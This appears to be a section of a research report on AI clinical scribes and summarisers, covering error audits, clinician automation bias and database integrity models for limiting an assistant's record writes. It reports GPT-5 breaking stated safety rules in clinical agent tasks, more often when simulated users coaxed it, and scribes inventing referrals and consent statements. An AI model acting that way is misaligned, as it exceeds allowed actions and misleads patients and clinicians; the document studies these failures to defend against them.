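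This doesn't mean that the three newer products leave out less. The strict panel verified 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected 10 because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks for allergies under "Allergies" might still miss one that appears only in the history.

Studies can agree more closely when they count in the same unit. Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, and 18% had an accidental omission. The figure for the three scribes is 15.4%.

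Similar results can also look far apart when one study counts errors per sentence and another counts notes with errors. Asgari and colleagues (2025), who have ties to a vendor, had 50 doctors annotate notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. If such errors occurred independently, a 25-sentence note would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one.

The census had no notes written by people, so it can't show whether AI scribes make records worse. Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared notes from eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters who didn't know who had written each note scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. In a vendor's study by Palm and colleagues (2025), reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Human notes evidently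 contain unsupported statements too, although 20% is high enough to suggest a broad definition of hallucination.

*Ambient AI scribes in clinical practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) was a randomised trial of two scribe products and a comparison group. The two scribe groups covered 48,349 real visits, far more than any of the note audits. But the trial mainly measured physicians' experience, and its information on errors came from surveys. Physicians can report only the errors they notice, so the trial can't provide an error rate for the notes.

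*Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British general practitioners, has the same limitation. Of its 1,003 respondents, 141 used an AI scribe in August 2025. Among these users, 55% thought the scribe's notes were better than standard ones, and 32% said errors occurred often or always. Those reporting frequent errors included 20 doctors (14% of all users) who described errors with significant to critical implications.

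### What Ontario bought

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose the scribes that it offers to health-care providers. Each vendor received the same two simulated recordings and submitted the resulting notes to medical evaluators. All 20 of the approved products had made mistakes:

- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
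- Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or the finding "no masses found".
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings.

These are counts of products, so they don't show what share of notes had an error. Vendors also produced the notes offline. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, so the test may make the products look better than they are.

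The mistakes had little effect on which vendors won approval. Accuracy was worth 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a product could have scored zero on it and still passed.

The invented referrals and blood tests also bear on how regulators classify scribes. According to Fox and colleagues, Australia treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician didn't state. Under guidance from July 2026 in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Ontario's results show that a product sold for summarising can add a recommendation by mistake.

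Both the British rule and Ontario's policy rely on the clinician's review. *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026), from 105.9 The Region, reports that the responsible minister responded to the audit by saying practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. But the Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors didn't have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed the notes. Experiments on clinicians are better than audits of notes for measuring how well reviewers catch errors.

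### What patients noticed

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began its own research after patients complained that AI scribes had put errors in their records. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people volunteered. Several of these people had found mistakes that staff had missed. One, a healthcare professional, noticed that a summary gave the wrong diagnosis, got it corrected and was told it was a typo.

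Another patient found a letter more accurate than some earlier ones. Forty-four volunteered stories can't show how common errors are, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Patients may also not know that there is AI-written text to check. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware that a scribe was used, either because there was none or because nobody had told them.

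*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases. A patient was wrongly told that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, after a scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination". This resembles a silent override of an authoritative source, the test result, although such results are often free text rather than structured fields. In another case, a note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Comparing the note with the medication list might have caught that error.

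### When the record and the conversation disagree

Fox and colleagues gave none of the three products a patient record. Their reviewers judged each note against the transcript, so the audit can't show what a scribe does when the record and the conversation disagree. Ontario's evaluators likewise judged whether the notes matched the recordings. How scribes handle such disagreements is the most important gap in the evidence on silent overrides.

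A note can match the conversation and still contradict the record. Suppose Ms Lind's record lists a penicillin allergy, but she tells her doctor she has no allergies because she is thinking of food. A scribe that writes "no known allergies" has made no error by the standard of these audits, even though the note conflicts with her allergy field. If the scribe had access to the field and wrote "penicillin allergy", the note would be safer, but a reviewer with only the transcript would count it as a fabrication. To audit a scribe that can read the record, reviewers need the transcript, the note and the values of the fields at the time of the visit.

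Access to the record would probably prevent some of the errors the researchers found. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%, but this calculation assumes that a record would prevent every error of those two kinds and cause no new ones. In every identity error, the scribe filled a gap with an invented detail instead of marking it as unknown. A record would fill some of those gaps, but it would also give the scribe a second source that might be out of date.

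### A chart summariser in daily use

Chart summarisers do work from the record. Duke University's health system built one, Scout, and made it available to 8,306 clinicians' accounts in July 2026. Scout answers a user's questions about one patient and gives a citation for every claim, which the user can click to open the source note or data point. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over eleven months.

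That study measured use, while an earlier randomised trial in seven specialties had tested accuracy. In the trial, clinicians finished tasks in 37.6% less time with Scout, and evaluators who didn't know which method had produced the work found it no less accurate. A manual review of 187 claims found no fabricated content.

This result is much better than the scribes', but the two aren't directly comparable. Zero out of 187 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. If each of the 80,465 tasks had produced a single claim, a 1% rate would mean about 800 fabrications. More importantly, a reviewer looking only for invented content would have passed the sentence that misled Ms Lind's doctor, because it came from a real note.

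The user's settings may determine whether Scout would find the allergy entry. Yeh and colleagues describe an option to expand the search beyond clinical notes to discrete data, their term for coded values. With that option off, Scout might base its answer on the notes alone.

Users can also limit the search to a period. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out searches of the whole record and replaced them with a two-year window. Searching the whole record had cost a median of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. In Ms Lind's case, a two-year window would exclude the misleading note from 2019, but it might also exclude the notes about her reaction in 2022. If staff had pasted the old sentence into a recent note, the summariser would find the copy but not the correction. A safer design would include the current allergy list whatever period the user chose.

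### A disputed statement of consent

Lawsuits over AI scribes have so far concerned privacy more than injuries. As of September 2026, no public malpractice cases were tied to scribes, according to *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026), but a physician and lawyer interviewed there warned that this doesn't mean there are none.

One privacy lawsuit also concerns false statements in notes. Jose Saucedo is suing Sharp HealthCare, which began using Abridge in April 2025. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports his allegation that the clinic recorded his appointment that July without telling him. He says he found out only when he read his notes. In the proposed class action, he also alleges that Abridge automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording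 and "consented", even when this had not happened. Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, according to the lawsuit's estimate.

These are allegations, and Sharp declined to comment on them. The case was still open when patients sued two other California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, on similar grounds, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. TechTarget dates the second suit to April 8, 2026.

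If the allegation is true, the cause may have been stock wording rather than a language model's mistake. Either way, a sentence in the note would have taken the place of a record that someone had asked for consent. A hospital could record consent in a structured field that staff must fill in, and let the scribe mention consent only if that field is marked yes.

The audio could show whether anyone asked Saucedo. But according to the complaint, the clinic told him that the vendor might keep the file for only about a month. Patients may not be able to obtain such recordings. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a ruling in which a Washington judge compared exam-room audio to a clinician's handwritten notes. A hospital that wants to check its scribe against the recordings has to draw its sample before they are deleted.

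## Studies of the people who read and sign AI drafts

Hospitals and regulators tolerate errors in AI-written notes largely because a clinician has to sign each one. Fox and colleagues call this "the reassurance offered" with AI scribes. If it holds, the draft really is only advisory, because a doctor will check its statement about Ms Lind's allergies before anyone acts on it. For that to work, the doctor has to:

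1. read the draft, including the line about allergies;
2. see the allergy field, or already know what it contains;
3. notice that the two differ;
4. correct whichever is wrong, in the place where the error would otherwise persist.

If each of the four steps succeeded 90% of the time once the earlier ones had, all four would succeed only 66% of the time. Most of the research examines whether reviewers notice errors. Much less of it examines whether they look at the field or make the correction in the right place.

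### Reading the draft

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of the 126 respondents, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT. On average, these users estimated that they checked 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Of the 56, 36 had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

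People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figure may be lower. Users who trusted the tools more checked less (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may make people careless, but people who rarely check also find fewer errors that would make them distrust the tools.

Software logs don't depend on anyone's memory, but they record only edits, not whether anyone read the draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of them. In the median note, the physician changed 9.0% of the words, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians made no changes to 143 notes (14.9%).

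It isn't clear whether 14.9% is too many notes to leave unedited. The physicians also rated 356 of their drafts and had no concerns about 68% of them, so a careful reviewer could have left far more than 15% unedited. But 5.3% of the rated drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. If the rate was the same among the unedited notes, about 60 of the 7,545 notes entered the record with such an error. The real number could be much lower, because the drafts physicians left unedited may have been the good ones.

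An edit rate mixes two things that a hospital would want to know separately:

corrections = errors in the drafts × share of errors the reviewer catches

If a doctor makes two corrections in 100 drafts, the drafts may have contained two errors or twenty. To work out what share the doctor caught, the hospital has to know how many errors there were, for example because it planted some. The number of words changed is also a poor measure of how much an edit matters. Deleting "No known drug allergies" from a 400-word note changes 1% of it, while shortening sentences for style might change half.

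The content of clinicians' edits is therefore more informative than the amount of editing. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at another Californian centre. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved a change to tests, procedures or orders and 27.3% a change to medications, but only 7.2% a change in language style. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug). This means many clinicians read the drafts closely enough to change facts. However, the sample contained only edited notes, and the researchers didn't check whether the old or new version was right.

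Clinicians can also ignore drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports, from a New York health system's logs, that 75 professionals used AI drafts of replies to patients only 19.4% of the time.

### Looking at the field

None of these studies recorded whether the reviewer opened a structured field. Guo and colleagues compared each draft with the final note and point out that most AI scribes have no direct access to the patient's chart. Such a scribe can't show the doctor a conflicting entry, and a doctor who doesn't suspect an allergy has little reason to check the chart for one.

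Eye tracking could fill this gap by showing how often doctors look at the allergy list before they sign a note. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* used eye tracking to study whether people who interpret chest X-rays with AI help go back to the image.

Checking the chart matters most when a doctor is reading a summary of it. A doctor who has just spoken to a patient can compare the scribe's note with their memory of the conversation, but the doctor who read Ms Lind's summary had never met her and had no memory of her to compare it with.

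*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing facts are harder to detect than hallucinations, presumably because a reader can at least see an invented fact. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* quotes from an online discussion in which a rehabilitation clinician complained that an AI-written discharge summary listed the new medications but not why the patient was on a certain dose of an anticonvulsant, or whether there had been a seizure. The medication record already contained the drugs, and the clinician needed the reasoning. This clinician noticed the gap, but someone less familiar with the drugs might not have.

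### Noticing planted errors

In the planted-error study closest to everyday drafting, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulated exercise. (This is separate from their 2025 test of two AI scribes.) Four drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

- a misspelled medication name;
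- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, whom the draft treated as having a stomach bug.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the one about the child. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

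Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft without edits. Since about 67% missed the average error, roughly a fifth to a third must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated every edited draft as reviewed would have counted these cases as successes.

The study had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so we can't tell how many of these physicians would have missed the sick child without a draft. Having to review 18 drafts in a row may also have made them more accepting than the New York staff, who ignored most of theirs.

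The usual explanation for such results is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". The report notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice on purpose can measure it:

| Participants and task | Comparison | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
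|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| AI-trained physicians, six written cases | Correct advice in all six | 84.9% | 73.3% (wrong in three of six) |
| Clinicians, diagnosis | No AI | 63% | 53% |

The mammogram figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The "AI" was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Real products are probably wrong less often.

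The physicians in the third row took part in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they were free to ignore the advice. The adjusted difference in accuracy between the groups was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three cases where the AI's advice contained errors, the group that saw those errors was about 28 points less accurate on those cases. But the control group got correct advice, so part of the gap reflects the help it received rather than harm to the other group from being misled.

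The last row, from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), avoids this problem because it compares wrong advice with no advice. It still shows a substantial loss of ten points.

These were hard diagnostic judgements. The conflict between "no known drug allergies" and "penicillins, anaphylaxis" is easy to notice when both are on the screen, so the results probably overstate how often a doctor would miss such a conflict. They are more relevant when the doctor sees only the draft, as in the study of patient messages.

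Better drafts may reduce errors in the record less than expected. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and the reviewer catches 80, so 20 errors reach the record. A new model cuts the errors to 20, but the reviewer, now used to good drafts, catches only six, so 14 reach the record. That is only 30% fewer errors in the record, even though the model makes 80% fewer.

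### Where review helps

Several studies are more encouraging. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial with 17 physicians in an eye department in Kyoto. Eight edited AI drafts of discharge summaries and referrals, and nine wrote the same documents themselves. Evaluators who didn't know how each document was written rated the edited drafts above the physician-written documents in most areas of quality. They rated unedited drafts lowest, so the physicians' editing evidently improved the drafts. The researchers planted no errors, though, so the trial doesn't show what share of mistakes the physicians caught.

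In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. The researchers conclude that cardiologists who oversee the model usually identify its hallucinations, and that the cardiologists and model together make fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% figure leaves out any hallucinations the cardiologists didn't notice.

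Review catches many errors, and clinicians may well write better documents with an AI draft than without one. Neither result shows that review is reliable enough to protect a particular value, such as an allergy.

### Correcting the right place

Even if Ms Lind's doctor notices the conflict and deletes the sentence from today's draft, the 2019 note still contains it, and next month's summary may repeat it. If the allergy field is wrong instead, correcting only the note won't stop the alerts.

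The studies of reviewers don't track corrections beyond the final text, so the best evidence of what happens next is indirect. In the statin study described earlier, fewer than a third of the patients with a reaction in their notes also had one in a structured field, so clinicians who know the right answer often put it only in the notes.

### A chatbot and a policy page

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case from outside medicine, the reader was a customer, not a professional. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot in November 2022 about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights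 for about $1,640 (Canadian), applied within the 90 days, and was refused.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why the policy page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

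The case resembles a silent override, except that the policy page was prose rather than a structured field. The company knew which source was authoritative, but the customer had no way to tell. Linking to the correct source did not protect the company.

The case supports few broader conclusions. Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision, and Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never submitted. A doctor also has professional duties that an airline passenger does not, so a court might well expect the doctor to check the allergy list. Still, calling a text advisory does not settle how readers or courts will treat it.

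### Showing the source

Vendors favour a link or quotation beside each claim as the remedy. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

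The effect of a source depended on whether the model was right:

| Situation | Physician saw support in a source | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have been more willing to see support for it. But the pattern fits Ms Lind's case, where a doctor who followed the link to her 2019 note would become more confident in a false statement. The link lets the doctor check where the claim came from, but the doctor also needs the allergy field beside it to find out whether the claim is still true.

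Showing people more detailed evidence may not change what they do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used an interface that matched individual claims in AI answers to evidence in scientific papers. They trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited the text about as much. Time pressure and a slow, complicated interface were among the reasons. The eight participants in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) had trouble with long source passages, and one suggested highlighting the sentence that supports each part of the answer.

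### Highlighting, withholding and confirming

Software can also direct the reviewer to doubtful sentences. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model score how well the source supported each sentence of a medical summary, and flagged sentences that scored below a threshold. They used sample documents to set the threshold so that no more than 15% of summaries should contain an unsupported sentence that wasn't flagged. The software also shows sentences from the source that seem important but are missing from the summary.

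In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, the share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with no increase in review time. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose less, to 60.3%. The rest of the gain apparently came from omissions that the software displayed but the clinicians did not identify on their own.

The software can also withhold its suggestion when it is likely to be wrong. In the selective-prediction study, this raised accuracy on the difficult cases from 53% to 62%, almost the level without AI, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present. Leaving "Allergies" blank in a summary carries a similar risk, so a note that the sources conflict would be safer.

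No comparable trial seems to have tested asking clinicians to confirm individual values, such as the allergy entry. The closest evidence is the drop in conflicting prescriptions after Partners HealthCare introduced its pop-up reminder.

### The cost of more prompts

The main objection to all these prompts is alert fatigue. Clinicians who see too many unhelpful warnings may start dismissing them unread, including the important ones. The allergy alerts described earlier are the obvious precedent, since prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. But an override rate is as ambiguous as an edit rate, because it doesn't measure how many alerts prescribers dismissed by mistake out of fatigue.

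The results in *CARE* allow a rough estimate of how many flags would be useful. Multiplying the share of unsupported sentences by the share of them that the software caught, then dividing by the share of all sentences it flagged, gives the proportion of flags that were right:

| Type of summary | Flagged sentences per summary | Flags that were right (estimate) | Source sentences displayed as possible omissions |
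|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from consultations | 3.7 | 28% | 15 |
| Radiology findings | 1.2 | 22% | 2 |
| Hospital stays | 2.3 | 39% | 71 |
| Discharge summaries | 8.1 | 36% | 236 |

A reviewer of a discharge summary would therefore see about three correct flags and five false alarms, which seems tolerable. But the 236 source sentences make up about two thirds of the source, so the reviewer might as well read the whole chart. Bedi and colleagues could reduce the number of sentences by accepting a higher risk of missed omissions.

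False alarms can also discredit a mostly accurate tool. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, participants' comments suggested that even minor perceived errors led some physicians to ignore the summaries entirely.

Prompts about structured fields could be much rarer if they appeared only when the draft and the field differed. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and must confirm four values for each would face 80 confirmations. If draft and field conflicted as often as the diagnoses did at the dental centres (14.8%), a prompt for each conflict would interrupt the same doctor about three times a day. However, the doctor would get no prompt for a conflict that the software failed to detect.

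## Who may change a field: formal integrity models applied to an AI assistant

Doctors miss many of the errors in AI drafts, so a clinic has to limit the effects of missed errors. At a minimum, a missed error shouldn't be able to change Ms Lind's allergy entry. Database designers and security researchers worked out rules for controlling changes before language models existed, mostly for company accounts and military computers. Those rules work well on an AI assistant's write path but help much less on its read path.

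### What a database can refuse

An integrity constraint is a rule that every stored state of a record, or every change to it, must satisfy. The database software tests each attempted change and refuses any that would break a constraint, no matter who or what attempted it. Four kinds are useful in a clinic:

| Constraint | Clinical example | What the database refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Type and code list | A dose is a number with a unit, and an allergy's status comes from a fixed list | "Probably fine" as a status |
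| Reference to an existing entry | Every allergy entry belongs to a registered patient | An allergy for a patient number that doesn't exist |
| Uniqueness | A patient has at most one active entry per allergen | A second penicillin entry with a different severity |
| Allowed changes | A status may go from "confirmed" to "refuted" only with evidence attached | A bare change to "refuted" |

Constraints catch malformed entries, but a false entry can be well formed. Suppose software mistranscribes what Ms Lind says and wrongly adds a confirmed aspirin allergy to her record. The entry passes all four checks because the code for aspirin exists, she is a registered patient, she has no other aspirin entry, and the rules allow new allergies.

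Two patients can have identical records even though only one is allergic to aspirin. Any rule based only on the record must treat them alike, so a more sophisticated constraint wouldn't solve this problem.

Simple checks can still enforce many of the rules on an AI agent's behaviour, as Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They used language models to write a synthetic safety policy of 88 rules for MedAgentBench, the set of clinical tasks described earlier. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 34 of the 57 rules that concerned the agent's own behaviour. They wrote checks for 23 of these. Another was already in the benchmark, and the other ten required medical knowledge they lacked, such as which dosage units suit which drugs.

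Without the checks, GPT-5 broke at least one of the 23 rules in 23% of tasks, even though the prompt contained the full policy. This rose to 62% when simulated users tried to talk it into violations. With the checks it broke no rules, and its success rate on the ordinary tasks rose from 59% to 67%. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent does better because it gets an error message and can try a safer action.

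Violations were certain to drop to zero because the checks refuse exactly the actions that counted as violations. The researchers couldn't enforce some rules in code, including bans on made-up information, which was also the problem in the aspirin example.

### Biba's levels of trust

In the 1970s, the US Air Force was planning a computer that people with different security clearances could share. Existing rules dealt with leaks of secret information. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) addressed the separate danger that an untrustworthy user or program might corrupt data that others rely on.

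Biba gives an integrity level, written il, to every piece of data and to every "subject", meaning a program running on someone's behalf. For simplicity, we can treat the doctor as a subject too. The strict version of the model has three rules:

- A subject may read data only if il(data) ≥ il(subject).
- A subject may change data only if il(data) ≤ il(subject).
- A subject may call on another subject only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

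These rules guarantee that information never moves up. Whoever reads an item is at or below its level, and whatever they then write is at or below theirs. However many readers and writers the information passes through:

il(last item) ≤ il(first item)

Suppose the clinic puts the allergy field and the doctor at level 3, and the notes and the AI assistant at level 1. The assistant may read everything but may write only notes, summaries and drafts. The 2019 sentence can't reach the allergy field by any route, however many summaries repeat it. But the doctor isn't allowed to read the notes or summaries, and no clinic could work that way.

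The report also describes two milder policies:

| Policy | Reading | Writing | Effect at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Only data at or above the reader's level | Only data at or below the writer's level | The doctor may not read an AI summary |
| Low-water mark | Anything, but the reader's level drops to that of the least trusted item read | Only data at or below the writer's current level | After reading a summary, the doctor can't update allergies until she starts a new session |
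| Ring | Anything, and levels never change | Only data at or below the writer's level | The doctor and the assistant read everything, but only the doctor can change the allergy field |

MITRE's report describes the low-water mark as having "rather disagreeable behavior", because a subject can lose the ability to modify its own work after reading a lower-integrity file. The policy may suit software better than people. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for the memory of AI agents, applies it to anything an agent derives from several sources, which receives the lowest authority among those sources. Only the owner can raise that authority.

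The ring policy fits an AI assistant best. Under it, the assistant may not call a program with a higher integrity level, such as the one that edits allergies. But it may leave a request, in effect a proposal, in a queue at its own level, where a trusted program or person may read it.

Biba distinguishes direct sabotage, in which someone writes into protected data, from indirect sabotage, in which a trusted party uses data that someone else has corrupted. For an AI assistant, these correspond roughly to the write path and the read path. The ring policy blocks only direct sabotage and leaves subjects responsible for checking what they read, so it allows a doctor who believes the assistant's summary to edit the field herself, even if the summary is wrong.

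Another variant blocks nothing but gives each item a "corruption level", the lowest level of anything that could have influenced it. A summariser could label its output this way, so that Ms Lind's allergy line would have the level of the 2019 note. But the levels can only fall, so if every doctor reads summaries, nearly everything they write will eventually have the lowest level and the labels will stop being informative.

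### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Biba's levels leave no ordinary way for untrusted information to become trusted, yet many allergy entries begin as something a patient said. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney offered a solution in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security. Companies had kept usable accounts for centuries even though clerks made mistakes and sometimes stole. They controlled which procedures could change the accounts and split each transaction so that nobody could complete a fraud alone. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the paper prompted a three-day workshop in October 1987.

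The model divides data into constrained items, which it protects, and unconstrained items, which include anything a user types. Only a certified program, called a transformation procedure, may change constrained items, and it must take them from one valid state to another. Verification procedures check that the constrained items are valid at a given moment. In accounting, this check is the audit, which balances the books and compares them with what is in the warehouse.

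Nine rules hold the model together. People have to certify five of them by examining the programs and permissions, and the system enforces the other four:

| Rule | Requirement | At Ms Lind's clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Certification 1 | Verification procedures establish whether constrained data are valid | A nightly check finds any patient listed with both a penicillin allergy and "no known drug allergies" |
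| Certification 2 | Each transformation procedure keeps valid data valid, for a stated set of items | The allergy program edits allergy entries and nothing else |
| Certification 3 | Permissions separate duties | Whoever proposes removing an allergy can't approve the removal |
| Certification 4 | Each procedure writes enough to a permanent log for someone to reconstruct the change | The log covers rejected proposals as well as accepted ones |
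| Certification 5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained input either converts it validly or rejects it, whatever the input | No text from the assistant can make the allergy program store an invalid entry |
| Enforcement 1 | Only certified procedures change constrained data | Nobody edits the allergy table directly |
| Enforcement 2 | Each user runs only the listed procedures on the listed items | A receptionist can change an address but not an allergy |
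| Enforcement 3 | The system authenticates every user | The assistant has its own account and doesn't borrow the doctor's |
| Enforcement 4 | Only certifiers change these lists, and they can't run what they certify | The manager who sets permissions can't approve allergy changes |

The assistant's prose is unconstrained data, however fluent or well sourced it is. The fifth certification rule governs how it is handled, and the words "whatever the input" rule out certifying the language model itself, because nobody can test a model on every possible conversation. But a clinic can certify a short conventional program that accepts a completed form and rejects everything else. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) divides the work the same way for an agent that tidies a user's files. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a small audited program allows or rejects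 it.

Like Biba's model, this one protects consistency more than truth. A certified procedure can store a valid entry for an allergy the patient doesn't have. Asking the patient or doing an allergy test, the clinical equivalent of the model's comparison with the warehouse, could expose the error.

### A write path for the assistant

Put together, these ideas give a path with five steps:

1. The assistant has read access to the record. It can write drafts and proposals but has no permission to change a field.
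2. To suggest a change, it submits a form that names the patient, the field, the old value, the new value, the evidence and the author.
3. Ordinary code checks the form. It confirms that the codes are valid, that the evidence exists and concerns this patient, and that the rules allow this change on this kind of evidence.
4. A person with authority over the field sees the old value, the new value and the evidence together, and accepts or rejects the proposal.
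5. The database makes the change only if the old value still stands, and logs it.

The limit in the first step has to be a permission rather than an instruction, because GPT-5 broke rules that were in its prompt. The fourth step resembles what vendors already offer. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) reserves the highest of its four levels for supervised agents and gives the example of an assistant that drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. Stating the old value and rechecking it at the end are additions to a simple queue.

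The final check prevents an approval from taking effect after the facts have changed. Suppose a doctor opens a proposal on Monday and accepts it on Wednesday, and on Tuesday a colleague recorded a new reaction. The proposal was about an entry that no longer exists in that form, so it should go back for another look. Comparing values isn't quite enough, because an entry might change from "confirmed" to "refuted" and back again in the meantime. Most designs therefore give each entry a version number that rises with every change:

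commit only if the current version = the version in the proposal

The approval must also apply to exactly what the person read. *L3M* (2026), a system for running AI agents, stores a human approval as a hash, a short code computed from the contents the person saw. Any later edit produces a different hash and so cancels the approval. Agents also can't grant themselves permissions.

Software that reviews a proposal also should not be able to rewrite it. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a checking model that can accept an answer, send it back for repair or abstain. It can't supply a replacement number, and it abstains if the answer fails a second time. A doctor who wants a different value can enter it under her own name.

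An approved write can still go wrong. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simulated record server that sometimes saved an entry but lost the reply, so the agent couldn't tell whether the write had succeeded. In 60 such tasks, Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates with automatic retries and five when it handled the missing replies itself. With the researchers' tool, MedGuard, which searches the record before and after each write to see whether the entry has appeared, there were no duplicates.

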